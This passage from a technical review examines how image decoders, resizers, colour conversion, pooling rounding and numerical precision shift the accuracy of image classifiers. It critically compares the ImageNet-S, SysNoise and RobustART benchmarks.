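These differences grow the more an image is shrunk. A picture of 500 by 375 pixels, a common size in ImageNet, shrinks by a factor of about 1.5 when its shorter edge becomes 256 pixels. A phone photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels shrinks by a factor of almost 12, so each output pixel covers about 137 source pixels, but OpenCV's bilinear resizing still uses only 4 of them. Tests on ImageNet files may therefore understate how much changing the resizer affects an app that works on full-size photos.

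Some programs avoid part of this work by shrinking the picture during decoding, which takes little computation because of the DCT. libjpeg-turbo and libjpeg version 8 do this differently when they reduce a picture to a half or a quarter of its size, so the decoder and the resizer aren't always separate sources of noise.

### Colour order, YUV and NV12

The simplest colour error is swapping the red and blue channels. OpenCV stores colours in the order blue, green, red, whereas Pillow, PyTorch and TensorFlow use red, green, blue. If a program passes OpenCV's array straight to a network that expects the other order, a yellow lemon (255, 255, 0) becomes cyan (0, 255, 255). Dakkak and colleagues point out that this mostly harms the classification of things that people recognise by colour. The error is easy to miss because the program can still label many pictures correctly.

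YUV causes subtler errors. Video hardware commonly uses a "limited" range, in which black has a brightness of 16 and white 235, while JPEG uses the full range from 0 to 255. *SysNoise* gives the limited-range conversion from an old television standard, BT.601:

$$Y = \mathrm{round}(0.2568R + 0.5041G + 0.0979B) + 16$$

with similar sums for $U$ and $V$, which centre on 128. To go back, the software computes

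$$B = \mathrm{round}\big(1.164(Y - 16) + 2.017(U - 128)\big)$$

and similar sums for red and green, then clips each result to the range from 0 to 255.

A violet pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 50 and 200 becomes $Y = 86$, $U = 186$ and $V = 139$ when converted using all six decimal places of the weights in *SysNoise*. Converting back gives 99, 50 and 199, because rounding has lowered red and blue by one level each. Many chips replace the decimals with fractions of 256, so that they can use whole-number arithmetic and drop the remainder. The same YUV values then give 99, 50 and 198. Some loss is unavoidable at this precision, since the limited range has only 220 levels for 256 shades of grey.

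Confusing full-range with limited-range brightness does more damage. If software treats full-range values as limited-range, it subtracts 16 from each and multiplies the result by 1.164. Values of 50 and 200 become 40 and 214, while those below 16 turn black and those above 235 turn white. The opposite mistake leaves blacks grey and whites dull. Either mistake changes nearly every number the network receives, though a person would still recognise the picture.

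NV12, a common layout for YUV data, stores 8 bits of brightness for every pixel and subsamples colour as most JPEGs do, so a pixel takes 12 bits on average instead of 24. Some hardware decoders use it, including the one in Huawei's Ascend 310 chip. Software that needs red, green and blue must first enlarge the colour channels, and can again use either the box or the triangle method.

*SysNoise* imitated this path by decoding pictures to red, green and blue, converting them to YUV with Huawei's software and then converting them back. A hardware decoder that outputs YUV directly would skip the first conversion, so the test may add rounding that a device would not. It may also miss differences in the device's own decoder.

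### Pooling size and numerical precision

After colour conversion, the pixels are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the software divides them by 255 to get decimals. When converting back, many programs cut off the fraction instead of rounding, so 0.5 becomes 127, not 128. The order of steps also matters. Dakkak and colleagues compared two orders with the same nominal constants. If the software divides a pixel of 200 by 255, subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.5, it gets 0.57. If it first subtracts 127.5 and divides by 127.5, it also gets 0.57, but a later division by 255 reduces this to 0.002.

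Inside the network, the size of a layer's output can depend on a rounding rule. In a max-pooling layer with an input of width $W$, a window of width $K$, padding $P$ on each side and a step (or stride) of $S$ between window positions, the output width is

$$O = \left\lfloor \frac{W - K + 2P}{S} \right\rfloor + 1$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down. In a ResNet, the usual values are $W = 112$, $K = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 2$, so the fraction is 111/2 = 55.5. Rounding down to 55 and adding 1 gives a width of 56. Some hardware rounds up instead (ceiling mode) and gets 57.

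The extra window extends past the edge of the input and covers only the last real column, which the previous window had already included. The added column repeats information, but it changes the layers that follow. A standard ResNet halves the width three more times, so 56 becomes 28, 14 and 7, whereas 57 becomes 29, 15 and 8. The last stage averages over the whole map, which now has 64 positions instead of 49, and the right and bottom edges of the picture count for more. This fits the map of differences in *SysNoise*, where the noise from this rule forms two bands at the bottom right. Standard vision transformers avoid the problem because they have no max-pooling layer.

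Two processors can also give different scores with the same layer sizes and weights, because computers round after each addition. The usual 32-bit format (FP32) keeps 23 binary digits after the leading 1, and the 16-bit format (FP16) keeps only 10. In FP16, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice to 2,048 changes nothing, but adding 1 + 1 first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. The same happens in FP32 with larger numbers. Software can compute a convolution by several methods that add numbers in different orders, so even two FP32 systems may give slightly different scores.

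FP16 is nevertheless precise enough for most weights. It stores 0.1 as 0.09998, an error of about 0.02%. The 8-bit format (INT8) is much coarser because it has only 256 possible values. To use it, the software chooses a step size $s$ and an offset $z$, and stores a number $x$ as

$$\bar{x} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(x/s) + z,\ -128,\ 127\big), \qquad \hat{x} = s(\bar{x} - z)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the value that the stored number represents. With $s = 0.05$ and $z = 0$, a weight of 0.73 becomes 14.6, which rounds to 15 and represents 0.75. A weight of 0.02 becomes 0, and one of 7.2 needs the number 144, which is out of range, so it clips to 127 and represents 6.35. A larger step would avoid the clipping but round everything else more coarsely.

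These errors can add up. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies inputs of 2, 3 and 4 by weights of 0.73, −0.41 and 0.28. The exact result is 1.46 − 1.23 + 1.12 = 1.35. In INT8 with the same step, the weights become 0.75, −0.40 and 0.30, and the result is 1.50. In a sum with thousands of terms, many but not all of the errors cancel. Chips may also use different step sizes or round halves differently, so "INT8" doesn't identify one exact computation. Engineers can train a network to tolerate this rounding, but *SysNoise* excluded such training, so its INT8 results describe plain conversion.

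### How a tiny difference changes the label

A small change in the input can alter the label only when the two highest class scores are close. Let $m$ be the leading class's margin over the runner-up. If the pipeline changes input value $i$ by $\delta_i$, and $g_i$ is the effect of one level of that value on the margin, then for small changes

$$m_{\text{new}} \approx m + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

and the label changes if the result is negative.

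Suppose the scores are 12.40 for "water bottle" and 12.38 for "bubble", a margin of 0.02. If one red value has $g_i = -0.03$, raising that value by one level makes the margin −0.01, and the label becomes "bubble". Wang and colleagues say that a difference in one pixel can change a prediction. It could happen this way, though a single value would rarely have so much influence.

Usually many values change at once. An input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose that changing any one value by one level moves the margin by 0.0001, and that a new decoder moves each value up or down by one level at random. Most of the effects cancel, and the margin typically moves by about $0.0001 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.04$. That would overturn a margin of 0.02 about three times in ten, and a margin of 0.2 almost never. An attacker who chose the direction of every change could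 move the margin by 15 with changes of the same size. This is the main reason swapping a decoder does much less harm than an equally faint attack.

Real system noise is less random than this. Changes from a new resizer follow edges, and a wrong brightness range shifts pixel values across the whole picture in a regular way. If a network relies on edges or contrast, the effects of these changes can add up and alter the predicted class even when its lead over the other classes is larger.

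Rounding the scores themselves can also affect the label when the top two are very close. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so scores of 12.399 and 12.401 both become 12.3984. The label then depends on how the software breaks ties, and it often picks the class listed first.

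## Experiments that swap the software and keep the image

The simplest way to measure system noise in the narrow sense is to keep a trained network and a set of image files fixed, change one piece of software between them, and measure accuracy again. Any change in accuracy must then come from the software. Most published figures come from two benchmarks by the same research group, ImageNet-S and SysNoise. Much of the accuracy loss attributed to decoders in their tables probably comes from resizing.

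### How the two benchmarks work

The three decoders in ImageNet-S are Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg, and the six resizing methods are nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic, each in Pillow and in OpenCV. Wang and colleagues change one step at a time, keeping Pillow's bilinear resizing when they vary the decoder and, they say, Pillow's decoder when they vary the resizer. Pillow's decoder and bilinear resizing are the defaults in PyTorch's example code. After shrinking and cropping, they save each picture as an array of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. Saving it as a JPEG would have changed the pixels again. At one byte per value, each version of the 50,000 test images takes up about 7.5 gigabytes. ModelTC's *ImageNet-S* (2021), the code that accompanies the dataset, can also generate the arrays as a program needs them, which its instructions recommend.

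*SysNoise* adds DALI as a fourth decoder and brings the number of resizing methods to eleven, adding box, Hamming and Lanczos filters from Pillow and area and Lanczos from OpenCV. It also converts pictures to YUV and back, makes max-pooling layers round their output size up instead of down, and runs the networks in FP16 and INT8. It covers 26 classification networks and measures every accuracy loss against the training pipeline, which used DALI's default decoding and resizing, FP32 numbers and pooling that rounds down. The whole benchmark, including its tests on other tasks, took about five GPU-years of computing, spread over many GPUs.

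### What each stage costs

The table gives accuracy losses in percentage points for three of these networks. MCUNet is a network for microcontrollers, with under a megabyte of weights. For decoders and resizers, the first figure is the average loss over the alternatives and the figure in brackets is the worst.

| Change | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | MCUNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (top-1 accuracy, %) | 76.39 | 73.12 | 63.40 |
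| Decoder | 0.98 (0.98) | 1.39 (1.39) | 0.41 (0.42) |
| Resizing | 0.75 (1.69) | 1.48 (2.43) | 4.02 (9.31) |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| FP16 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| INT8 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Pooling size | 1.24 | no such layer | no such layer |
| All combined | 3.95 | 5.03 | 9.97 |

The wrong resizer causes the largest loss in all three networks. FP16 is practically harmless, with a loss of at most 0.05 points across the 26 networks. INT8 barely affects ResNet-50, but MobileNetV2 loses 0.77 points. The colour losses are small here, though some vision transformers lose about a point.

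*SysNoise* reports its largest classification loss, 9.97 points, for MCUNet, and nearly all of it comes from one bad resizer. The median combined loss across the 26 networks is 4.3 points. The combined changes reduce ResNet-50 to 72.4% and the smaller ResNet-34 from 73.6% to 69.3%, so a team that has to deploy one of them on different software should still prefer ResNet-50. *SysNoise* describes the changes as making ResNet-50 less accurate than ResNet-34, but that comparison uses ResNet-34's accuracy on its original pipeline.

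Object detection suffers more than classification. A detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it, and its score, mean average precision (mAP), depends on both the labels and the placement of the boxes. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, scores 37.4 when built on ResNet-50. Changing the pooling size lowers that by 3.1 points, about 8% of its score, while the ResNet-50 classifier loses less than 2% of its accuracy from the same change. A likely reason is that the extra row and column shift positions inside the network, which matters more for a box than for a label.

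Detectors also have steps that classifiers lack. Many enlarge their internal maps to combine coarse and fine detail, and using bilinear instead of nearest-neighbour interpolation for this lowers the same detector's score by 1.7 points. Software can also differ in whether it counts one extra pixel when computing the edges of a box, and that difference lowers the score by 2.4 points.

### Decoder losses that are partly resizing losses

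For decoders, the average and worst losses in the table are almost the same, so Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg must all have fallen short of DALI by about the same amount. The main table in Wang and colleagues shows the same pattern. For each of its 13 networks, accuracy under the three decoders differs by at most 0.04 points, and accuracy under DALI is between 0.7 and 2.0 points higher.

The paper states that all 13 networks were trained with Pillow, yet all 13 do best under DALI. This is odd, because a network usually does best on the pipeline it trained with. For the four sizes of MobileNetV2, the DALI scores equal the accuracies that *SysNoise* reports for its DALI-trained networks; the standard size scores 73.120 in one paper and 73.12 in the other. Subtracting the other decoders' scores from DALI's reproduces the 2023 decoder losses for all four to within 0.01 points. These four are almost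 certainly the same networks in both papers, and the other nine were probably trained with DALI too.

Wang and colleagues also tested a standard ResNet-50 from a Microsoft repository. It scores about 75.6% with Pillow, OpenCV or FFmpeg and 75.0% with DALI, as expected of a network trained with Pillow.

The DALI-trained networks had learned from images that DALI both decoded and resized. The decoder tests used Pillow's bilinear resizing, so they seem to have changed both steps at once. In the resizing tests, the 2021 ResNet-50 scores 78.1% under DALI. Without DALI's decoder, it scores 77.4% with Pillow's bilinear method and 78.0% with OpenCV's. Across the 13 networks, switching from Pillow's resizer to OpenCV's recovers between 44% and 89% of the gap to DALI, so resizing probably causes about half or more of the loss attributed to the decoder. The rest may come from DALI's simpler way of enlarging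 the colour channels.

The detection results fit this explanation. *SysNoise* trained its detectors with Pillow and found that changing the decoder lowered their mAP by at most 0.04 points. It concluded that decoders affect classification but have almost no effect on detection. However, the two tasks started from different training pipelines, and that difference explains the contrast at least as well.

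One result, from a table that appears in both papers, conflicts with all of this. The table covers ResNet-50s trained with one decoder and run with another. The Pillow-trained network scores 76.4% with Pillow or OpenCV but 75.3% with FFmpeg. Yet in the 2021 paper's main table, FFmpeg and Pillow give almost identical results, and the downloaded ResNet-50 scores slightly higher with FFmpeg (75.622%) than with Pillow (75.600%).

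An appendix to *SysNoise* casts further doubt on the 1.1-point loss. It reports results for a "learning-based" decoder, in which a neural network rebuilds the compressed picture. With this decoder, the Pillow-trained and OpenCV-trained networks score 75.310% and 75.368%, exactly the same as with FFmpeg. At least one of the two tables must be mislabelled, so the 1.1-point loss is poor evidence about FFmpeg. It is safer to conclude that Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg were nearly interchangeable as decoders in the versions tested.

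The 2021 table also has smaller errors. Each network's average over the six resizing methods was calculated by dividing the sum by seven instead of six. ResNet-50's average therefore appears as 66.4%, although its six scores lie between 76.7% and 78.0% and the true average is 77.4%. The standard deviations are correct, so the comparison of how steady the networks are still holds. RegNetX-400M's average over decoders appears as 57.78% instead of 70.78%. The resizing tests also seem to have used OpenCV's decoder, not Pillow's, because their Pillow-bilinear scores match the OpenCV decoder scores almost exactly. This changes the results by at most 0.03 points.

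### The resizer used in training sets the cost

Wang and colleagues also trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of the six resizing methods and tested it on all six. Here are three of those networks, with top-1 accuracy in per cent:

| Tested with | Trained on Pillow bilinear | Trained on Pillow nearest | Trained on OpenCV bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 74.9 | 75.8 |
| Pillow nearest | 72.2 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
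| Pillow bicubic | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.4 |
| OpenCV nearest | 72.1 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.3 | 76.0 | 76.7 |
| OpenCV bicubic | 74.1 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

The size of the drop depends on the direction of the swap. A network trained with Pillow bilinear loses 4.4 points when deployed with Pillow nearest, while a network trained with Pillow nearest loses 1.1 points in the reverse swap.

Antialiasing probably explains most of this. Switching from Pillow's bilinear method to its bicubic one, which also antialiases, lowers the first network's accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Switching to OpenCV's bilinear method, which doesn't antialias, lowers it by 1.2 points, and OpenCV's sharper bicubic method lowers it by 2.5. A network trained only on smoothly shrunk pictures seems to handle jagged edges and false patterns badly. Training on jagged pictures exposes a network to these flaws from the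 start, and it then has less trouble with smooth pictures.

The accuracy lost to nearest-neighbour resizing therefore varies between ResNet-50s. The 2021 paper's network, apparently trained with DALI, loses 1.4 points, while the downloaded network, trained with Pillow, loses 5.0. This may also be why the paper gives the accuracy difference as 1 to 5% in some places and up to 2% in another.

The comparison between the two bilinear methods is probably the most relevant to engineers, who could easily replace one with the other and assume that nothing has changed. Training with Pillow and deploying with OpenCV lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, and the reverse lowers it by 0.8. The network trained with OpenCV bilinear also scores at least 75.2% on all six methods. OpenCV therefore looks like the safer choice for training when the deployment software is unknown, though there was only one training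 run per method.

### Whether the losses add up

A deployed system can change the decoder, resizer, colour format and precision all at once. If the losses were independent, the combined loss would roughly equal the sum of the single ones:

$$\Delta_{\text{combined}} \approx \Delta_{\text{decoder}} + \Delta_{\text{resize}} + \Delta_{\text{colour}} + \Delta_{\text{precision}} + \Delta_{\text{pooling}}$$

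The figures in *SysNoise* can be used to test this by adding up the worst loss at each stage and comparing the sum with the combined loss. For MCUNet the two are equal, at 0.42 + 9.31 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 9.97 points. For ResNet-50 they are close, with a sum of 4.06 and a combined loss of 3.95. ViT-Base, the largest of the standard vision transformers, has a combined loss of 2.89, less than the sum of 3.41. Swin-Tiny, a small transformer that applies attention within local windows, has a combined loss of 4.93, more than the sum of 3.92. Across all 26 networks, the combined loss is above the sum for 13, below it for 12 and equal to it for MCUNet. At first sight, the sum is a fair guide on average but can be wrong by a point or two for any one network.

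But the near match for ResNet-50 occurs because two large deviations cancel. When *SysNoise* added the changes to this network one by one, the new resizer lowered accuracy by only 0.71 points, although the worst resizer lowers it by 1.69 by itself. INT8 lowered accuracy by 1.09 points in this sequence, compared with 0.06 by itself. *SysNoise* infers that noise from different input steps can overlap and that other noise may magnify errors inside the network.

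The overlap may come partly from how the benchmark measures single losses. If the decoder change came first, it accounted for 0.98 points of the loss and the resizer added 0.71, for a total of 1.69. The benchmark lists the same loss for the worst resizer alone, which suggests that the "resizing" loss already included the switch away from DALI's decoder. The MobileNetV2 figures support this. In the 2021 table, where no resizing test used DALI's decoder, the standard size scores 73.12% under DALI and 70.69% with Pillow nearest. The 2.43-point difference equals its worst resizing loss in 2023, and the other three sizes match in the same way.

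Adding the decoder loss to the resizing loss therefore counts part of the damage twice. If the same is true for all 26 networks, the sum should exclude the decoder loss, and the loss from making all the changes together is then larger than the sum for 23 of them. For ResNet-50, the sum without the decoder loss is 3.08 points, but the combined loss is 3.95. In that case, testing each change separately would usually underestimate the loss from changing the whole system.

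One plausible explanation is that a change of resizer can leave many pictures correctly labelled but with a smaller margin between the two highest scores, and the small errors of INT8 can then change some of those labels. Neither paper reports margins, so this remains a guess.

In detection, the loss from combined changes can be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate losses. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 loses 10.67 points of mAP, close to the sum of 10.56. With ResNet-34 it loses 10.25, against a sum of 9.05. *SysNoise* suggests that changes to pooling and to the enlargement of internal maps reinforce each other in detectors because both disturb positions. But RetinaNet also has both changes, and it loses about a point less than the sum with either ResNet.

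### Single training runs, older networks and later tests

All the classification figures come from ImageNet, whose pictures are fairly small. The networks date from 2021 or earlier, and *SysNoise* used old software versions, such as Pillow 6.2.1 and PyTorch 1.8.1. The tests imitate deployment on ordinary graphics processors, except for the YUV conversion, which used Huawei's software. *SysNoise* leaves tests on real deployed systems to future work.

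*SysNoise* repeated its measurements for ResNet-18 and found differences in accuracy below 0.0001%. One picture in 50,000 is 0.002%, so the repeated runs must have given identical accuracies. Because these runs used the same trained network, they don't show how much the accuracy losses would change if someone trained it again.

Several networks in the two papers share a design but have different weights, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much decoder loss varies between training runs. ResNet-50 loses 0.74 points in the 2021 paper and 0.98 in the 2023 paper, while ResNet-101 loses 0.67 and 0.68. The training settings may also have differed, so the gaps may not be due to chance alone. Still, a difference of 0.2 points between two networks in these tables is weak evidence that one is less sensitive to the choice of decoder.

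Neither benchmark reports instability. In the 2021 table, ResNet-50's scores with the Pillow and OpenCV decoders differ by 0.018 percentage points, a net difference of nine correctly classified pictures. Only nine pictures could have switched between correct and incorrect, or hundreds could have switched in each direction and nearly cancelled out.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of either benchmark with current networks. The *SysNoise* website invites researchers to submit results for new models, but the code for ImageNet-S hasn't been updated since March 2022. Recent work on the same software mostly measures speed. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) found that for large camera files, the choice of decoder changed loading speed by at most 9% relative to Pillow, averaged over four processors. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026) compares whole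 loading pipelines and warns that their different arithmetic can produce different pixels, but it doesn't measure how this affects a classifier. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* does compare predictions across software and hardware, but it searches for altered images that make them disagree, so it can't show how often predictions differ on ordinary images.

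The closest recent test is in Shocher's *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026). He cropped 50 camera photos to 2,047 pixels square and shrank them to 255, either directly or in five steps with the same routine. Ideally, both routes would give the same picture. With common routines from Pillow, OpenCV and scikit-image (a Python library for image processing), the five-step route changed 2% to 44% of the labels from ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Small. Pillow's Lanczos filter was the steadiest, and a cubic method from scikit-image was the least steady.

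These percentages are not comparable with the accuracy losses above, because Shocher had no true labels and counted every changed prediction, including changes from one wrong label to another. He also compared two routes through one library, while ImageNet-S compares libraries. Most apps make fewer than five reductions in a row, though an app that shrinks a stored thumbnail makes two. For every library routine he tested, random noise of the same strength changed at least as many labels on average, so the networks don't seem to be especially sensitive to resizing errors.

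## Comparisons of architectures under matched training

The networks in *SysNoise* differ in their training as well as their design. A ResNet and a vision transformer are usually trained with different optimisers and data augmentation, and either difference could make one network steadier than the other. Tang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of design by training 49 architectures in nearly the same way. They concluded that CNNs withstand system noise better than transformers, and transformers better than MLP-Mixers. That order is doubtful, because one pair of results in their tables contradicts part of it and a better training recipe removes more than a third of one transformer's variation between pipelines.

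### How RobustART matched the training

The 49 architectures in RobustART are 37 CNNs, 10 transformers and two MLP-Mixers. An MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches, as a vision transformer does, but combines them with fixed weights instead of attention. RobustART trained every network on ImageNet for at most 100 epochs (passes through the training set), in batches of 512, with the same random crops, flips and colour changes. The whole benchmark took about 20 GPU-years.

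The training was not fully matched. The CNNs were trained with SGD, a basic method of adjusting weights. The transformers and Mixers were trained with AdamW, which adapts the size of each adjustment, because training them with SGD fails, and they had a much lower learning rate. When Tang and colleagues switched some CNNs to AdamW, ResNet and RegNetX mostly became less robust to attacks, natural corruptions and system noise, but two lightweight designs, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2, became more robust. The accuracy of one MobileNetV3 rose from 69.2% to 73.6%. The CNNs' shared recipe therefore seems to suit ResNets but disadvantage some lightweight CNNs.

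The benchmark also includes 1,200 networks from architecture search, which explores designs automatically. Training each one separately would have taken far too much computation, so the team trained three "supernets", large networks that contain many smaller ones sharing the same weights, and sampled the smaller ones. They drew 600 at random to study size. In the other 600 they varied one feature at a time, such as the input size or the depth.

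### How much the recipe and the input size matter

The five steadiest of the 49 architectures by NSD are all CNNs: EfficientNet-B4, DenseNet-201, ResNeXt-50, ResNeXt-101 and ResNet-152. The ranking against attacks is very different, with ViT-type transformers in the top four places.

The recipe suits those transformers badly. With it, ResNet-50 reaches 76.3% accuracy, but ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, reaches only 66.7%, with an NSD of −0.652. Tang and colleagues also trained ViT-B/16 with a recipe designed for transformers, which alters the training images more heavily. Its accuracy rose to 75.1% and its NSD to −0.409. Because the architecture was the same, the 37% smaller spread must come from the training. The paper gives the CNNs' NSDs only in a graph, so it is harder to say how much of the gap to them this closes.

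Individual training choices also affect how stable a network is under system noise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made ViT-B/16 more stable. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which is more than ten times larger than ImageNet-1K, made both ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 less stable, though it helped both handle natural corruptions.

Results under the matched recipe more directly challenge the claim that transformers beat Mixers. Mixer-B/16 has an NSD of −0.618, slightly better than ViT-B/16's −0.652. One pair can't overturn a comparison of whole families, but that comparison is itself weak because the benchmark includes only two Mixers.

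The resizer used in training can affect a network's sensitivity to resizing methods more than its architecture does. Wang and colleagues measured the standard deviation of accuracy over six resizing methods. For ResNet-50, it was 2.02 points after training with Pillow bilinear, 0.63 with OpenCV bilinear and 0.46 with Pillow nearest. Across the 13 architectures in their main table, it ranges only from 0.47 to 0.87. If all the networks in RobustART were trained with the same resizer, the comparison doesn't favour any one design, but a different resizer might have produced a different ranking.

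Input size may explain much of why EfficientNet-B4 came first. The EfficientNet family scales up the input along with the network, so B0 takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, B2 260 by 260, and B4 normally 380 by 380. A typical ImageNet picture has to be shrunk for B0 but slightly enlarged for B4. If the benchmark tested B4 at its normal size, B4 would largely avoid the differences in antialiasing between resizers.

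The results in *SysNoise* fit this explanation. The paper used 224-pixel inputs for every network outside the EfficientNet family. The worst resizer lowers EfficientNet-B0's accuracy by 3.79 points, more than twice the drop for ResNet-50, which has almost the same accuracy and the same input size. The drop then shrinks steadily to 0.93 points for B4. Tang and colleagues' results are evidence against the explanation, because they found no clear effect on system noise when they varied the input size of their sampled networks.

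Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) object in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* that RobustART's matched training produces inferior networks. Their benchmark compares 55 models, including some of the strongest of the time, each trained with a recipe that suits it. This helps people choose a finished network, whereas matched training is meant to help researchers explain why one network is more robust than another. The objection is fair for ViT-B/16, since few people would deploy a version that scores 66.7%. However, none of the ten datasets in their benchmark varies the decoder or the resizer, so their results can't show which architecture handles system noise best.

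### Differences between families in SysNoise

*SysNoise* is closer to the comparison a buyer would make, because it kept each network's original training recipe except for preparing the data with DALI. The table groups eight of its networks by accuracy and shows how many percentage points of accuracy they lost. The decoder column gives the average loss, and the resizing column gives the worst-case loss.

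| Network | Accuracy (%) | Decoder | Resizing | Colour | INT8 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 75.61 | 1.04 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 3.21 |
| MobileNetV2-1.4 | 75.84 | 1.01 | 2.15 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 5.04 |
| RegNetX-1.6G | 76.29 | 0.84 | 1.88 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 4.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39 | 0.98 | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 3.95 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.83 | 0.75 | 3.79 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.39 |
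| Swin-Tiny | 81.32 | 0.18 | 1.76 | 1.21 | 0.76 | 4.93 |
| ViT-Small | 81.58 | 0.57 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.68 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 82.03 | 0.71 | 1.74 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2.65 |

These figures don't support a general advantage for CNNs. Among the five networks near 76% accuracy, ViT-Tiny, the only transformer, has the smallest combined loss. ResNet-50's combined loss includes a change of pooling size, which doesn't apply to the other four because they have no max-pooling. But ViT-Tiny also loses less than the other three CNNs. Near 82%, ViT-Small and EfficientNet-B3 lose almost the same amount, and Swin-Tiny loses almost twice as much as either.

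The families differ in which changes hurt them. The three Swin transformers lose 0.1 to 0.2 points when the decoder changes, while the four standard ResNets lose 0.7 to 1.0. With colour conversion, the Swins lose about 1.0 to 1.2 points and the ResNets 0.1 to 0.2. An engineer whose chip outputs YUV might therefore prefer a ResNet, while one who only has to replace DALI with Pillow might prefer a Swin.

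The decoder losses probably include the effect of a change of resizer, so Swin's small loss suggests that it also tolerates the switch from DALI's resizing to Pillow's. But with the worst resizer, Swin-Tiny loses 1.76 points, about as much as ResNet-50 does.

Nobody has established why the families differ. Tang and colleagues also found Swin steadier than ViT under system noise, and conjecture that it behaves like a CNN because it applies attention within small windows and works from fine detail to coarse. But in *SysNoise*, Swin is sensitive to colour conversion like the ViTs rather than the CNNs, and it loses less accuracy than either group when the decoder changes. If this design made Swin behave like a CNN in general, it should have lost much less to colour conversion.

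Another possibility is that attention averages information over many patches, which dampens small errors along edges but not a slight shift in overall colour. This is also a conjecture, and it fits the evidence only partly, since the pixel maps in *SysNoise* show that colour conversion often changes edges and corners too. Training does not obviously explain the losses from colour conversion either, because recipes for transformers usually include strong random colour changes, which should make a network less sensitive to it.

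Pretraining may be a simpler explanation for the transformers' small accuracy losses when the decoder changes. ViT-Base scores 84.6% in *SysNoise*, 18 points more than ViT-B/16 under RobustART's matched recipe, so it probably started from weights trained on a larger image set. If other software had prepared those images, the network would have learned from more than one pipeline and would lose less accuracy when switched away from DALI.

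### Larger networks usually lose less

Within most families, larger networks lose less accuracy when the image decoder or resizer changes. In *SysNoise*, the average loss from changing the decoder falls from 1.98 points for a quarter-width ResNet-18 to 0.68 for ResNet-101, and from 1.63 to 0.61 across the RegNets. The loss from the worst resizer falls similarly.

Wang and colleagues found the same trend for resizers but no clear relation between size and robustness to decoders. The disagreement seems to arise because they calculated the spread over Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg, which gave nearly identical results for every network. In their figures, the gap between these decoders and DALI does clearly shrink with size, from 1.14 points for ResNet-18 to 0.67 for ResNet-101, and from 1.79 to 0.71 across the RegNets.

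Lightweight designs tend to lose more than ordinary networks of similar accuracy. Averaged over the alternative resizers, MobileNetV2-1.4 loses 1.65 points of accuracy and ResNet-50 loses 0.75. MCUNet loses the most of all 26 networks when the resizer changes, but when the decoder changes, it loses less than a quarter as much as a half-width ResNet-18 of similar accuracy.

The trend reverses for some kinds of noise, with larger models losing more. From ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base, the loss from colour conversion rises from 0.46 to 0.93 points and the loss from INT8 from 0.68 to 1.12. ResNet-101 also has a larger combined loss than ResNet-50 (4.50 against 3.95 points), perhaps because it is much more sensitive to INT8.

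Larger networks are more accurate and leave a wider margin between the two highest scores, which may partly explain the usual trend. It can't be the full explanation, because EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 have similar accuracies but very different losses from resizing.

Among networks sampled from supernets, larger ones resisted natural corruptions better, but Tang and colleagues saw no apparent effect of size on system noise. This evidence is weaker than the sample of 600 networks suggests, because they share the weights of only three supernets and so are closer to three training runs than to 600 independent ones. A small and a large network from the same supernet also share many of the filters that first process the pixels. One untested explanation is that sensitivity to decoders and resizers depends mainly on those filters, in which case size would make little difference within a supernet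 even though it matters between networks trained separately.

### Weaknesses of NSD

RobustART ranks networks on system noise only by NSD, which measures how steady a network's accuracy is, regardless of how high it is. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet-50 with six resizing methods. The standard version scored between 70.6% and 75.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.27. A version trained heavily against attacks scored between 53.9% and 54.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The attack-trained version is about six times as steady by this measure, but the standard version is at least 15 points more accurate with every resizing method.

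NSD can also miss a loss that affects every alternative equally. The half-width MobileNetV2 scores 64.94% with DALI, its training pipeline, and between 62.94% and 62.98% with Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg. The standard deviation over those three is 0.02, which looks almost perfect, even though switching from DALI to any of them lowers accuracy by about 2 points. NSD can reflect such a loss only if the comparison includes the training pipeline.

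The NSD also depends on which pipelines are included. In the main table of Wang and colleagues, ResNet-50's six resizing scores have a standard deviation of 0.55. Adding its three decoder scores, all close to 77.4%, lowers this to 0.44 for the same network. NSDs calculated from different lists of pipelines are therefore not comparable. RobustART's list leaves out colour conversion, numerical precision and pooling, so a network could do well on it and still lose a lot of accuracy in deployment, as Swin does with colour conversion.

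*RobustMQ* supplements the standard deviation with relative accuracy loss:

$$\mathrm{SNI} = \frac{\mathrm{ACC} - \mathrm{ACC}_s}{\mathrm{ACC}}$$

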